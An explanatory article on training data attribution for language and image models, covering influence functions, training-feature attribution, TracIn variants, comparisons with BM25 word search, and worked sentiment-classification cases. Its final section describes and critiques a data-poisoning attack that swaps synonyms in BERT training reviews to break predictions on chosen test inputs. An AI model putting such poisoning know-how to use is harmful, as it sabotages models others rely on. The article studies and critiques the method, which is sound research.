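Koh and Liang derived the basic formula in 2017, when they asked how the test loss would respond to a small change in a training input. In a text, the quantity that can change slightly is the embedding $e_k$ of the training example's $k$-th token. Differentiating the influence on the test loss with respect to this embedding gives

$$\nabla_{e_k} I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -v^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_{e_k} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

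where $v$ is again the gradient of the test loss with respect to the parameters. Once $u = H^{-1}v$ is available, $u^\top \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is a single number, and one more backward pass gives its gradient for every token of the training example at once, so there is no need to erase words one at a time.

Koh and Liang mainly used the formula to alter training images so that a classifier would make mistakes. They also remarked in their 2017 paper that the formula can identify the features of a training example most responsible for a prediction, although Bacha and George (2025) write in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that nobody recognised this use at the time.

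### Training-feature attribution

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues developed the idea into training-feature attribution (TFA) in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, a 2021 preprint that they published the following year. TFA uses feature attribution to explain any score for the influence of a training example. Their main example is the gradient above, and they also try integrated gradients.

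They illustrate TFA with a classifier that has wrongly learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of toxicity. The test message is "yo! that's sick", and one of the influential training messages is "shut up!". Someone reading the training message would probably attribute its influence to the words, but TFA could highlight the exclamation mark.

To get one number per token, Pezeshkpour and colleagues average the entries of the gradient, so a token's score can be positive or negative. Token scores from plain gradients don't add up to the example's influence, but those from integrated gradients add up to the influence of the real training text minus that of a blank text with the same label.

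A single prediction can have hundreds of influential training examples, so the token scores need to be presented in a readable form. One option is a heatmap of the most and least influential examples, with each token shaded by its score. Heatmaps are useful for patterns that no single word captures, such as a large overlap between the two sentences of an inference pair, but a person has to find these patterns by reading the examples.

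To find artifacts that consist of single words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues take the top and bottom $k$ per cent of training examples by influence, pick the highest-scoring token from each example, and sort these tokens by frequency. With 5,000 training reviews and $k = 10$, this covers 1,000 reviews.

The remaining variant trains a logistic regression model to tell the most influential training examples from the least influential ones, using only the words in each. Words with large weights are associated with influence. This variant uses no feature attribution, so it can't distinguish a word that makes a review influential from one that merely occurs in the same reviews. If the influential reviews were mostly about horror films, "horror" could get a large weight without affecting any review's influence score.

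All three variants can reveal a pattern that the test input doesn't contain, which a saliency score for the test input can't do. They also depend heavily on which test inputs the user chooses to explain. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set, one containing inputs on which the artifact causes wrong predictions.

### Cheaper influence scores

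Computing full influence functions for many test inputs takes too long for this kind of search. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, published earlier in 2021, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues needed about five minutes per test sentence, even with only the top five layers of BERT. All 1,821 test sentences in their sentiment dataset would have taken six days. TFA therefore usually uses a score that is faster to compute.

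In the table, $v_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and $f$ is the vector that the network passes to its final layer. A positive influence or gradient score here means that the training example lowers the test loss, which is the reverse of the earlier convention.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Influence function | $v^\top H^{-1} v_z$ |
| RelatIF, limiting the change in parameters | $v^\top H^{-1} v_z \,/\, \lVert H^{-1} v_z \rVert$ |
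| RelatIF, limiting the change in losses | $v^\top H^{-1} v_z \,/\, \sqrt{v_z^\top H^{-1} v_z}$ |
| Gradient dot product | $v^\top v_z$ |
| Gradient cosine | $v^\top v_z \,/\, (\lVert v \rVert \lVert v_z \rVert)$ |
| Euclidean similarity | $-\lVert f_{\text{test}} - f_z \rVert^2$ |

Influence functions tend to return outliers, which affect many predictions at once. To address this, *RelatIF* (short for relative influence; Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) selects the training example that changes the test loss most for a fixed amount of change in the model.

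Suppose the parameters can move at most a distance $\delta$. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ moves them by about $\epsilon \lVert H^{-1} v_z \rVert$, so the largest weight allowed is $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} v_z \rVert$. Multiplying this by the influence of $z$ gives the largest possible change in the test loss, which is $\delta$ times the first RelatIF score. The score depends only on the direction in which $z$ moves the parameters. The second version instead limits the expected squared change in the model's losses, and it ranks training examples in the same order as the score that Pezeshkpour and colleagues use.

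Barshan and colleagues listed the top five training images for each of 10,000 test images. With influence functions, these 50,000 places contained only 4,869 different images, and the model gave them a mean probability of 0.511. With RelatIF, they contained 26,430 different images, with a mean probability of 0.928. RelatIF's explanations were therefore more specific and more typical of the data.

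Unlike influence functions, RelatIF does not estimate what would happen if the training example were absent. When Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked example, removing RelatIF's choice changed the model about ten times less than removing the one chosen by influence functions. They accept that outliers may be more useful for debugging the training data. RelatIF remains in use. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) ranks training sentences by a relative-influence score in its search for those behind a language model's grammatical preferences.

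RelatIF also complicates TFA, because its denominator depends on the words of the training text too. A word that raises the example's influence on the test prediction can still get a negative token score because it also increases the example's overall effect on the parameters.

The gradient dot product and gradient cosine drop the Hessian. This made little difference when Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked 500 training examples. The dot product's ranking was close to that of influence functions, and the cosine's was close to that of RelatIF. But rankings can be highly correlated and still contain systematic errors. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian for a model that separates handwritten ones from sevens, every training image of a seven seemed to help the model classify a test image of a seven, although many were harmful.

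Euclidean similarity does not use the loss or the training label, and computing it takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second per test sentence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues concede that it may not reflect influence at all. TFA applied to this score shows which words bring the training text closer to the test text in the model's internal representation.

### Tracing influence through training

TracIn adds up a training example's effects over the course of training instead of estimating them from the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts with the case where each training step uses one example. The influence of an example $z$ is the net reduction in test loss over all the steps that use $z$. The influences of all training examples therefore add up to the total drop in test loss during training.

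A step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$. To first order, the test loss therefore falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two loss gradients. Tracing every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up this product over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_i)^\top \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_i)$$

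The first-order step is accurate. On a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes in loss per step correlated at 0.978. Relying on a few checkpoints is riskier, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint, because loss gradients are small once the model fits the data.

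TracIn and influence functions can disagree about duplicates. If the training set contains two copies of a review, removing one may change nothing, so leave-one-out retraining, which influence functions approximate, would give each copy almost no influence. TracIn assigns influence to both copies for the steps in which the model learned from them.

### Splitting influence among shared words

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, apply TracIn to the embedding table alone and call the result TracIn-WE, for word embeddings. The table has one row $E_w$ for each word $w$ in the vocabulary. A text's loss has a non-zero gradient only for the rows of words that occur in it, so the dot product reduces to a sum over shared words. For one checkpoint, leaving out the learning rate, it is

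$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, z \,\cap\, z_{\text{test}}} \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial E_w}^\top \frac{\partial L(z_{\text{test}})}{\partial E_w}$$

Each factor is a saliency gradient of the loss, rather than of a label's score, summed over every occurrence of the word. TracIn-WE therefore joins the two halves of the explanation directly, by multiplying a word's gradient in the training text by the same word's gradient in the test text. The words' contributions add up exactly to the total, and the method requires no Hessian or other second derivatives.

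Yeh and colleagues show the split on a toxicity classifier. A training comment labelled non-toxic tells someone who is "too lazy to fix tags" that they are helping AI take over, and closes with "end it. kill it now." It counts against the toxic label of two test comments, but through different words:

| Test comment, labelled toxic | "lazy" | "end" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses someone of being too lazy to remember anything | −7.6 | −0.3 | −9.2 |
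| Politely urges the reader towards suicide | −0.25 | −3.12 | −3.45 |

The negative scores mean that the training comment is harmful to both predictions. (Yeh and colleagues print an extra minus sign in their formula, but these numbers and their description of helpful examples fit the version without it.) The word scores they list for the second comment sum to only −2.98. The list omits the comma and the apostrophe, which also occur in both texts and probably account for the rest of the score.

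Although TracIn-WE matches words by spelling, its gradients pass through the whole network and so depend on context. The word "not" had similar importance in each of four inference pairs. Its contribution, however, was 0.34 for two pairs that used it as a negation and had the same label, −0.12 when the labels differed, and only −0.05 when one pair used it in "not only".

Texts with no words in common still share the special tokens that mark the start and end of an input. Yeh and colleagues tested whether these tokens carry enough information by considering only the 5,000 training comments with the least overlap. Removing the examples that TracIn-WE ranked highest lowered the model's score for the correct label by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.006 for TracIn on the last layer. The effect disappeared when they left the common tokens out of TracIn-WE. However, they kept the embeddings fixed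 during training in this test. With trainable embeddings, removing examples chosen by any method did not change the predictions.

### First layer or last layer?

Most researchers who restrict influence scores to one layer choose the last. Yeh and colleagues argue for the embedding layer because of what they call cancellation. Nearly every training example has a gradient for the last layer's parameters. Many of these gradients point in opposite directions, so the parameters hardly move, yet each example still gets a large influence score from them. A rare word's embedding gets gradients from only a few texts, so less of the gradient cancels out.

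The cancellation ratio measures how much the gradients cancel out during training. It divides the total length of all the gradients by the distance that the parameters actually moved. In a small convolutional news classifier, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer, 2,966 for the last layer, and 16,789 for the bias parameters, which are constants that the network adds regardless of the input. Leaving out these 102 bias parameters made TracIn noticeably better at finding training examples whose removal changed a prediction.

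Yeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT models, removed between 10 and 100 of the most helpful training examples for each test input, and retrained ten times. For news articles, the score of the correct label fell by an average of 0.166 with TracIn-WE and 0.021 with TracIn on the last layer. For toxic comments, it fell by 0.100 and 0.013. Matching words alone does not explain these large gaps, because a version that replaced the embedding gradients with a standard measure of word overlap lowered the score by only 0.090 for news articles and 0.067 for toxic comments.

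Vitel and Chhabra challenged both the explanation and the choice of layer in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (November 2025). They tested four models, from RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) to Mistral (7 billion), on eight language-understanding datasets. They flipped 20% of the training labels, fine-tuned each model, and scored the training examples separately for each group of layers. Then they removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained, and measured accuracy. They repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

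The cancellation ratio hardly predicted which layers worked best. Its correlation with accuracy lay between −0.3 and 0.3 for every group of layers. Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding parameters with high cancellation can improve the scores. Suppose a mislabelled example has a gradient of 3 for some weight, and a clean example has a gradient of −3. The gradients cancel, so the weight never moves and its cancellation ratio is infinite. But their dot products with a validation gradient of −1 are −3 and 3, so the weight still separates the mislabelled example from the clean one.

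This proof rules out cancellation as a general criterion but doesn't show how often such cases occur. The results for individual layers are also less unfavorable to TracIn-WE than the paper's title suggests. The table gives the share of comparisons each group of layers won against other groups, using TracIn scores. The shared-word column is for a variant of TracIn-WE that keeps only the ten tokens with the largest gradients.

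| Model | Shared words | All embeddings | Best attention layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The last layer did worst in all four models, as Yeh and colleagues would expect. Attention layers near the start or middle often did better than the embeddings, especially with influence scores other than TracIn. The last layer caught up only when Vitel and Chhabra changed how they combined scores across validation examples. Replacing the average with a voting scheme moved it from twelfth to first in the overall ranking for Mistral. For Llama, no choice of layer and score beat removing training examples at random.

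The two papers also measure different things. Yeh and colleagues look for the examples behind one prediction, whereas Vitel and Chhabra look for mislabelled examples that lower accuracy overall. Vitel and Chhabra also kept the embeddings frozen during fine-tuning. TracIn is meant to follow parameter updates, and frozen embeddings are not updated, so their test may understate how well the embedding layer works in a fully trained model.

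In hybrid methods, the choice of layer affects both accuracy and how influence can be divided among words. Only the embedding table has separate parameters for each word, so TracIn can't split influence exactly among words in attention layers. If those layers give better influence scores, finding the responsible words requires TFA or erasing words one at a time.

### A case with a known answer

Bacha and George test the logic of TFA on ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$. In all training examples but one, $x_2$ is zero. The exception is $(0, c)$ with label $c$, so it is the model's only source of information about $x_2$. With penalty $\lambda$, the prediction for a test point $(0, t)$ is

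$$\hat y = \frac{t c^2}{c^2 + \lambda}$$

In this model, the prediction is a sum of terms, one for each feature of each training example. Only the term for feature 2 of the exceptional example is nonzero, so the decomposition identifies the only informative feature of the only informative example.

The methods that work on neural networks are less successful here. Suppose $c = t = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, and the squares of $x_1$ over the other training examples add up to 10. The table shows each method's result for the informative example, with influence measured on the prediction.

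| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact decomposition | 0 | 0.909 |
| Influence lost by erasing the feature | 0 | 0.083 |
| Gradient of the influence | −0.900 | −0.744 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −0.744 |
| Gradient of the gradient cosine | 0 | 0 |

Erasing identifies the right feature but greatly underestimates its effect. Without this example, the prediction would fall from 0.909 to 0, but the influence function estimates that it would fall by only 0.083 because the model already fits the example well.

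The plain gradient gives the larger value to feature 1, even though that feature is zero in this example and contributed nothing. The value is correct. If feature 1 increased slightly while the label stayed the same, it would explain part of the label, and the weight of feature 2 would fall at exactly the rate shown. The gradient measures the effect of changing a feature rather than how much the feature contributed. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes feature 1 from the explanation but leaves feature 2 with a negative sign.

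Bacha and George use the gradient of the cosine between the training and test examples' loss gradients for their image experiments. This method misses both features because the two loss gradients already point in the same direction, so no small change can increase their cosine.

### Training-feature attribution on images

Real images rarely match so perfectly, but Bacha and George still obtain plausible maps from networks trained on photographs. They chose the gradient cosine after influence functions mostly returned atypical images. Because raw pixel gradients are noisy, they average each map over many copies of the training image, each with random noise added.

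The maps depend on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the person's region was most influential when the test image showed a person, and the dog's region was most influential when it showed a dog. In another case, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and its map was concentrated on the dog.

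To check the maps numerically, the researchers trained a small network on 90% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 most helpful images from the remaining 10%. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each helpful image, replaced the rest with the dataset's mean, and trained the network on the masked image. For comparison, they repeated this, keeping randomly chosen pixels instead.

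| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels lowered the test loss more than random ones did, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. This is some evidence that the maps find useful regions, but the test is narrow. Although Bacha and George call it retraining, the network took only one training step on each masked image, which is close to the situation from which they derive the gradient cosine. The images also came from outside the original training set, so the test cannot show which pixels had shaped the network.

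The random baseline may also be too easy to beat. High-scoring pixels probably lie close together and preserve part of an object, while random pixels are scattered. A comparison with randomly placed patches would have been more informative. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the 1,000 pairs of images share only 50 test images.

An experiment with a planted artifact gives clearer evidence. Bacha and George added a red square to the training images of sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such test image, Grad-CAM, a common feature attribution method for images, highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the square, which appeared only in training images. TFA highlighted the square in an influential training image.

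In a follow-up on CIFAR-10, they added a coloured square to some of the training images of dogs, varying the share from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network misclassified ships with the square as dogs more often, and more of the highest-scoring pixels in harmful training images fell inside the square. The maps therefore tracked the network's dependence on the square, which was known to come from the altered training images.

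### Three questions about training words

The hybrid methods differ in the quantity that they explain, so their answers aren't interchangeable.

| Question | Quantity | What the explanation names | Do the word scores add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a training example raise the saliency of a test token? (Meng and colleagues) | $I(z, s_t)$ | A test token and a training example, plus a training word after erasing words | No |
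| Which words give a training example its influence on a prediction? (TFA) | $\nabla_{e_k} I(z, z_{\text{test}})$, or the gradient of a cheaper score | A training word | Not with plain gradients |
| How much influence passes through a word that both texts contain? (TracIn-WE) | Product of the word's two loss gradients | The same word in both texts | Yes, for the embedding layer |

One of Meng and colleagues' test sentences calls a film vulgar and mean, "but i liked it". The salient token is "liked", and one of the training reviews that contribute most to its saliency praises "one of the best, most understated performances of jack nicholson's career". Their method marks "best" as the word responsible for that contribution. TracIn-WE would give "best" a score of zero because the word doesn't occur in the test sentence. It could assign this review influence only through shared tokens, which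 are the comma, the "'s" and any start and end tokens. TFA could mark "best", but it could also mark "understated" if that word affected the prediction without making "liked" more salient.

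## Worked cases: what paired explanations look like

The review praising Jack Nicholson comes from one of Meng and colleagues' three worked cases. All three use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews with sentiment labels. For each test sentence, they list the top training sentences and mark the responsible word in each. For the first two test sentences, they explain the predictions of both BERT and a TreeLSTM, an older kind of network that combines words by following the sentence's grammatical tree.

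### Two favourable reviews

In the first test sentence, "i loved it!", the salient token is "loved". Both models retrieve "i loved this film" and "old people will love this movie". The TreeLSTM also retrieves a sentence predicting that the director Ken Russell would love the film. BERT's list ends with "i like this movie a lot!", the only one of the ten sentences without a form of "love". Most of the others contain "love" rather than "loved", which a model usually stores as a separate token. The method can link the two forms because influence passes through all the model's parameters.

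The TreeLSTM's fifth training sentence recommends "an ideal love story" to viewers who dislike the usual saccharine kind. Here "love" refers to a genre, not the reviewer's reaction. Meng and colleagues conclude that the TreeLSTM confuses the two senses, and that BERT performs better because it doesn't make such mistakes. One training sentence is too little evidence for this. The TreeLSTM classified "i loved it!" correctly, and a favourable review of a love story could strengthen its response to "loved" without causing any errors. If the model confuses the senses, it should rate negative reviews of love stories too positively, and more so than BERT does. Meng and colleagues don't report testing this.

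The second test sentence ends "but i liked it". For its salient token, "liked", both models retrieve the short review "i like it". Several of the other training sentences are also concessive, meaning they grant one point and then set another against it. BERT's top sentence calls a film about the philosopher Jacques Derrida "all but useless" as an introduction to his ideas but "invaluable" as a portrait. It shares no content words with the test sentence. Both contain "but", though in the Derrida review it is part of "all but", meaning "almost", and "however" marks the contrast.

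BERT also retrieves a review that finds a sequel sillier than the first film "but still a very good time". The TreeLSTM's list includes a similar review of a film that is less fresh than its predecessor but has enough high points. A search for "like" and "liked" would miss all three sentences, so this case is the best sign that the method does more than match keywords.

The word scores don't confirm that the structure matters, though. In the two reviews of sequels, the marked words are "good" and "enjoyable", not "but", and "enjoyable" belongs to the clause that criticises the film. These reviews might therefore be influential simply because, like "i like it", they contain positive words and have a positive label. One could check by rewriting them as praise without the concession and recomputing their influence.

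### The misclassified review

The third case is the misclassified complaint that begins "the best way to hope". The five training reviews that contribute most to the saliency of "best" for the wrong label, positive, use the word in different ways:

| Phrase in the training review | Use |
|---|---|
| "very silly – and in the best way" | Praise, as part of "best way" |
| "the best in recent memory" | Praise |
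| "one of the greatest films" | Praise, without the word "best" |
| "another best of the year selection" | Praise |
| "the best way to describe it" | Neutral, introducing a comparison with two other films |

The training reviews listed for the correct label, negative, clearly fit "lowering". Their marked words are "shallower", "below", "minimum", "lower" and "forget". One reviewer calls the film *Below* "well below expectations", and another writes that "low comedy" doesn't come much lower. The classifier had therefore learned to treat such words as criticism, but in this review "best" outweighed them.

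The two explanations partly overlap. If the classifier has two labels, their probabilities add up to 1, so a token's saliency scores for the two labels are equal in size and opposite in sign. "Best" and "lowering" are then at opposite ends of the same ranking. The second list is still useful because it shows which training reviews support the correct reading.

Meng and colleagues conclude that the model can't fully separate the positive "best" in "another best of the year selection" from the neutral "best" in "the best way". But the last review in their table uses "the best way to" just as the test review does. If that review is labeled positive, the model may have learned to treat the whole phrase as a sign of a positive review, rather than confused two senses of "best".

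The two diagnoses imply different model behavior and different repairs. If the model confuses the senses, other neutral uses of "best", such as "best known for", should also push predictions towards positive. If it has learned the phrase, "the best way to" should have a larger effect than those other uses. To repair confused senses, one would add negative reviews with many neutral uses of "best". For a learned phrase, a few negative reviews containing "the best way to" might be enough. Meng and colleagues changed training data in other experiments but did not test this diagnosis by changing the data and retraining.

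Worked cases are useful because a person can read the explanation in a minute and form a specific hypothesis about the error.

These cases are poor evidence that the explanation is correct. Meng and colleagues don't say how they chose the three sentences, or how often the method returned something unreadable. Sun and colleagues repeat the cases in their survey and write that both models "successfully detect the salient part". But a token that looks right to a reader isn't necessarily the one the model used.

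There is also no comparison with simpler methods. Ordinary influence functions might have retrieved the same reviews without a saliency score. A word search might have too, since 17 of the 23 training sentences listed for "loved", "liked" and "best" contain a form of the salient word. Randomly chosen positive reviews containing "best" would probably look just as convincing.

### Do influential examples just share words with the test input?

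The same doubt applies to training data attribution in general. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that tracing a single test example favours training examples that resemble it on the surface, and they propose measuring influence on an abstract concept instead. Their evidence includes a comparison with BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words, and does not use the model whose prediction needs explaining.

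Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned a language model, mT5, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, then chose facts that the model could state only after fine-tuning. They tested how well each method found the training sentences that express a given fact. The table shows each method's best mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a correct sentence always comes first and 50 if the first correct sentence always comes second.

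| Method | Real facts | Synthetic facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn | 62.4 | 100.0 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| TracIn and similarity combined | 67.7 | 100.0 |

On real facts, BM25 outperformed the other methods without any tuning, even though Akyürek and colleagues had made the task easier for those methods by having them rank only the correct sentences and about 300 others instead of the whole training set. TracIn worked best on the embedding layer, the part of the model closest to the words.

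Akyürek and colleagues gave each invented entity in the synthetic facts four spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and paraphrased the relations between entities. This reduced the overlap in wording, and BM25 fell behind. Its lead on real facts therefore depends partly on how closely the questions match the training text. The synthetic facts were also new to the model, which helps TracIn, because a fact that the model has already partly learned produces only small gradients during fine-tuning.

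The main reply to the objection is that the model may have learned from those shared words. A classifier that treats "best" as praise presumably learned this from reviews containing "best", so an accurate explanation should list such reviews. Word overlap is a problem only if the influence score adds no information beyond it.

Yeh and colleagues also ran their removal test on natural language inference, where a version of TracIn-WE clearly outperformed word overlap combined with the loss gradients. Removing the training pairs that TracIn-WE ranked highest lowered the correct label's score by an average of 0.198, compared with 0.004 for the pairs chosen by the other method.

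### Finding a fact and finding its cause

Akyürek and colleagues count a training sentence as correct if it states the fact. This suits a search engine, but the model may have learned the fact from other sentences. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces a gradient-based attribution method of the same name, tests this by retraining. On the real facts, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1), far behind BM25's 0.77. The researchers then removed training texts chosen in three ways and fine-tuned a smaller mT5 model again:

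| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Highest BM25 scores | 10% |
| Texts that state the facts | 12% |

The model could still answer most of the questions after losing the texts that stated the answers. It may have combined other facts or learned from a pattern. For example, a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it work out that a person from Korea is Korean. BM25 was better than TRAK at finding statements of a fact, but worse at finding what the model needed to answer.

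In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found the same split in a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25 was better than their influence method, TrackStar, at finding sentences that state a fact. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved sentence. The sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25's and 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact. This is weaker evidence than retraining, because gradient methods already estimate roughly the effect of a single training step.

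The advantage over BM25 isn't guaranteed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, repeated the removal experiment with several attribution methods. Removing the examples TRAK chose with its standard score lowered accuracy by only 8%, even at the largest number of removals. Removing its choices lowered accuracy by 40% when the gradients came from a different loss function, one that doesn't shrink when the model is confident.

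In a separate test, Yu and colleagues taught a model invented functions and added distractors, documents that copied the form of the test question but described an irrelevant function. The distractors reduced the influence method TRAK's success at finding the right documents to almost zero. BM25, a word search, still did well because each function had a unique name.

Results for grammar are similarly mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) looked for the training sentences that teach a model particular constructions. For reflexives such as "himself", all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the construction, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. The influence methods did better than BM25 on two of the other three constructions.

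Some of the apparent failures may be indirect evidence. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* supports this with retraining. Removing influential sentences that did not contain the construction under study lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences chosen by BM25. The influential sentences had about half as much word overlap with the test sentences as BM25's choices did.

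An influential example may even help because it differs from the test input. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) points out that training on a dissimilar text can also reduce the loss on a test input, so the most helpful examples need not be the most similar.

### A test for "best"

To separate influence from word overlap, one would compare training examples that share the same words with the test input but differ in influence. Such examples usually exist. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents by influence and by BM25, a measure of word overlap, for each of 100 queries to a language model with a billion parameters. On average, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.1, so the two measures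 are related but far from interchangeable.

For the misclassified review, one could split the positive training reviews that contain "best" into two equal groups by their influence on the word's saliency. The groups should have similar lengths and BM25 scores. One would then remove each group in turn, retrain with several random seeds, and measure the saliency of "best" and the probability of the positive label. If removing either group had the same effect, a word search restricted to positive reviews would have explained the error just as well. If removing the more influential group lowered both measurements much more than removing the other group, the influence scores would provide information beyond the shared word.

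## Retraining experiments: editing training text to break or repair predictions

Meng and colleagues ran two experiments in which they edited training text, retrained the model and measured its accuracy, first to try to break predictions and then to try to repair them. If their method finds the training words that make a test token salient, changing those words should change what the retrained model predicts. They didn't run the removal test described above for "best".

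### Breaking predictions with synonyms

Most attacks on text classifiers edit the input to a trained model. For example, an attacker might replace a few words of a film review with synonyms until the classifier gets the review wrong. Meng and colleagues instead edit the training reviews and leave the test review unchanged, so the attack takes effect only when a model is trained on the edited data. They call the edited reviews adversarial examples, although tampering with training data is more commonly called data poisoning.

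One version of the attack lowers the saliency of the token that supports the correct label, so the retrained model should rely less on that token. The other version raises the saliency of a token that supports a wrong label.

In one example, a favourable review of *A Thousand Acres* contains the salient words "finest" and "greatest", and BERT gives the positive label a probability of 0.782. To weaken the effect of those words, the method changes "perfect" to "flawless" in a favourable training review of a different film. To strengthen the effect of the test review's negative words, such as "underwhelming", it changes "horrible" to "awful" in an unfavourable training review. The replacements come from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and the training labels stay the same. The method uses the synonym with the largest effect according to the formula for an edited training example.

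Meng and colleagues tried this with BERT on two datasets: IMDB, which contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and AG News, which contains news articles on four topics. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models in per cent. The first column is the number of training examples edited for each test example.

| Edits per test example | IMDB, lower the right token | IMDB, raise a wrong token | IMDB, both | AG News, lower the right token | AG News, raise a wrong token | AG News, both |
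|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | – | 76.8 | 82.0 | – |
| 2 | 52.0 | 60.5 | 48.7 | 63.3 | 71.5 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 35.3 | 18.4 | 36.2 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 18.4 | 30.6 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 3.9 |

Lowering the saliency of the right token did more damage than raising the saliency of a wrong one, regardless of the number of edits. Doing both did only slightly more damage. Meng and colleagues suggest that it is easier to draw a model away from the right words than towards the wrong ones.

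### Why the accuracy figures are hard to interpret

IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, so an attack that makes one edit per test review makes up to 25,000 edits, enough to change every training review once. At twenty edits per test review, the total is half a million. The number of different training reviews edited may be much smaller, since influence functions often return the same outliers for many test inputs. Meng and colleagues don't report how many different training reviews were edited, or explain what happens when two test reviews require different edits to the same training review.

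AG News has 120,000 training articles and 7,600 test articles, so one edit per test article changes at most 6.3% of the training set. Accuracy still falls by 17.6 points, which is the more impressive of the two results. However, Meng and colleagues write that they retrained the model "on the newly generated training examples", which could mean the whole training set with the edits in place or only the edited articles. If they used only the edited articles, training on 7,600 articles might lower the accuracy by itself.

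The attack also uses the test set, including its labels, to choose the edits. The results therefore show how well someone can sabotage predictions on inputs known in advance. To find out whether the edits damage the classifier more generally, one would choose them using half of the test reviews and measure accuracy on the other half.

The experiment also lacks a control with random synonym replacements. Replacing one word in each of 25,000 reviews might lower accuracy somewhat regardless of which words change. A good control would make the same number of replacements in randomly chosen training reviews, and a stricter one would edit the influential reviews but choose the words at random. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the influence scores and how much from the editing itself.

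The lowest accuracies are the hardest to explain. A model that had lost the useful information would do about as well as guessing, which gets about half of the IMDB reviews and a quarter of the AG News articles right. An accuracy of 0.0% on 25,000 reviews means the model got at most 12 right, so reversing its answers would give an almost perfect classifier.

Replacing some words with synonyms in the training text could reverse the sentiment the model associates with them. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "finest", 90 of them positive and 10 negative. If the attack replaces the word in 85 of the positive reviews, 5 positive and 10 negative ones still contain it. A classifier that only counted words would then associate "finest" with criticism and misclassify test reviews that use it as praise.

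This could account for accuracy somewhat below chance, but it seems unlikely to flip the prediction for nearly every test review. The reviews Meng and colleagues print contain many evaluative words, and an attack would have to reverse most of them. BERT also learns from a large body of ordinary text before it sees any film reviews, so "flawless" in a positive training review should still teach it something about "perfect".

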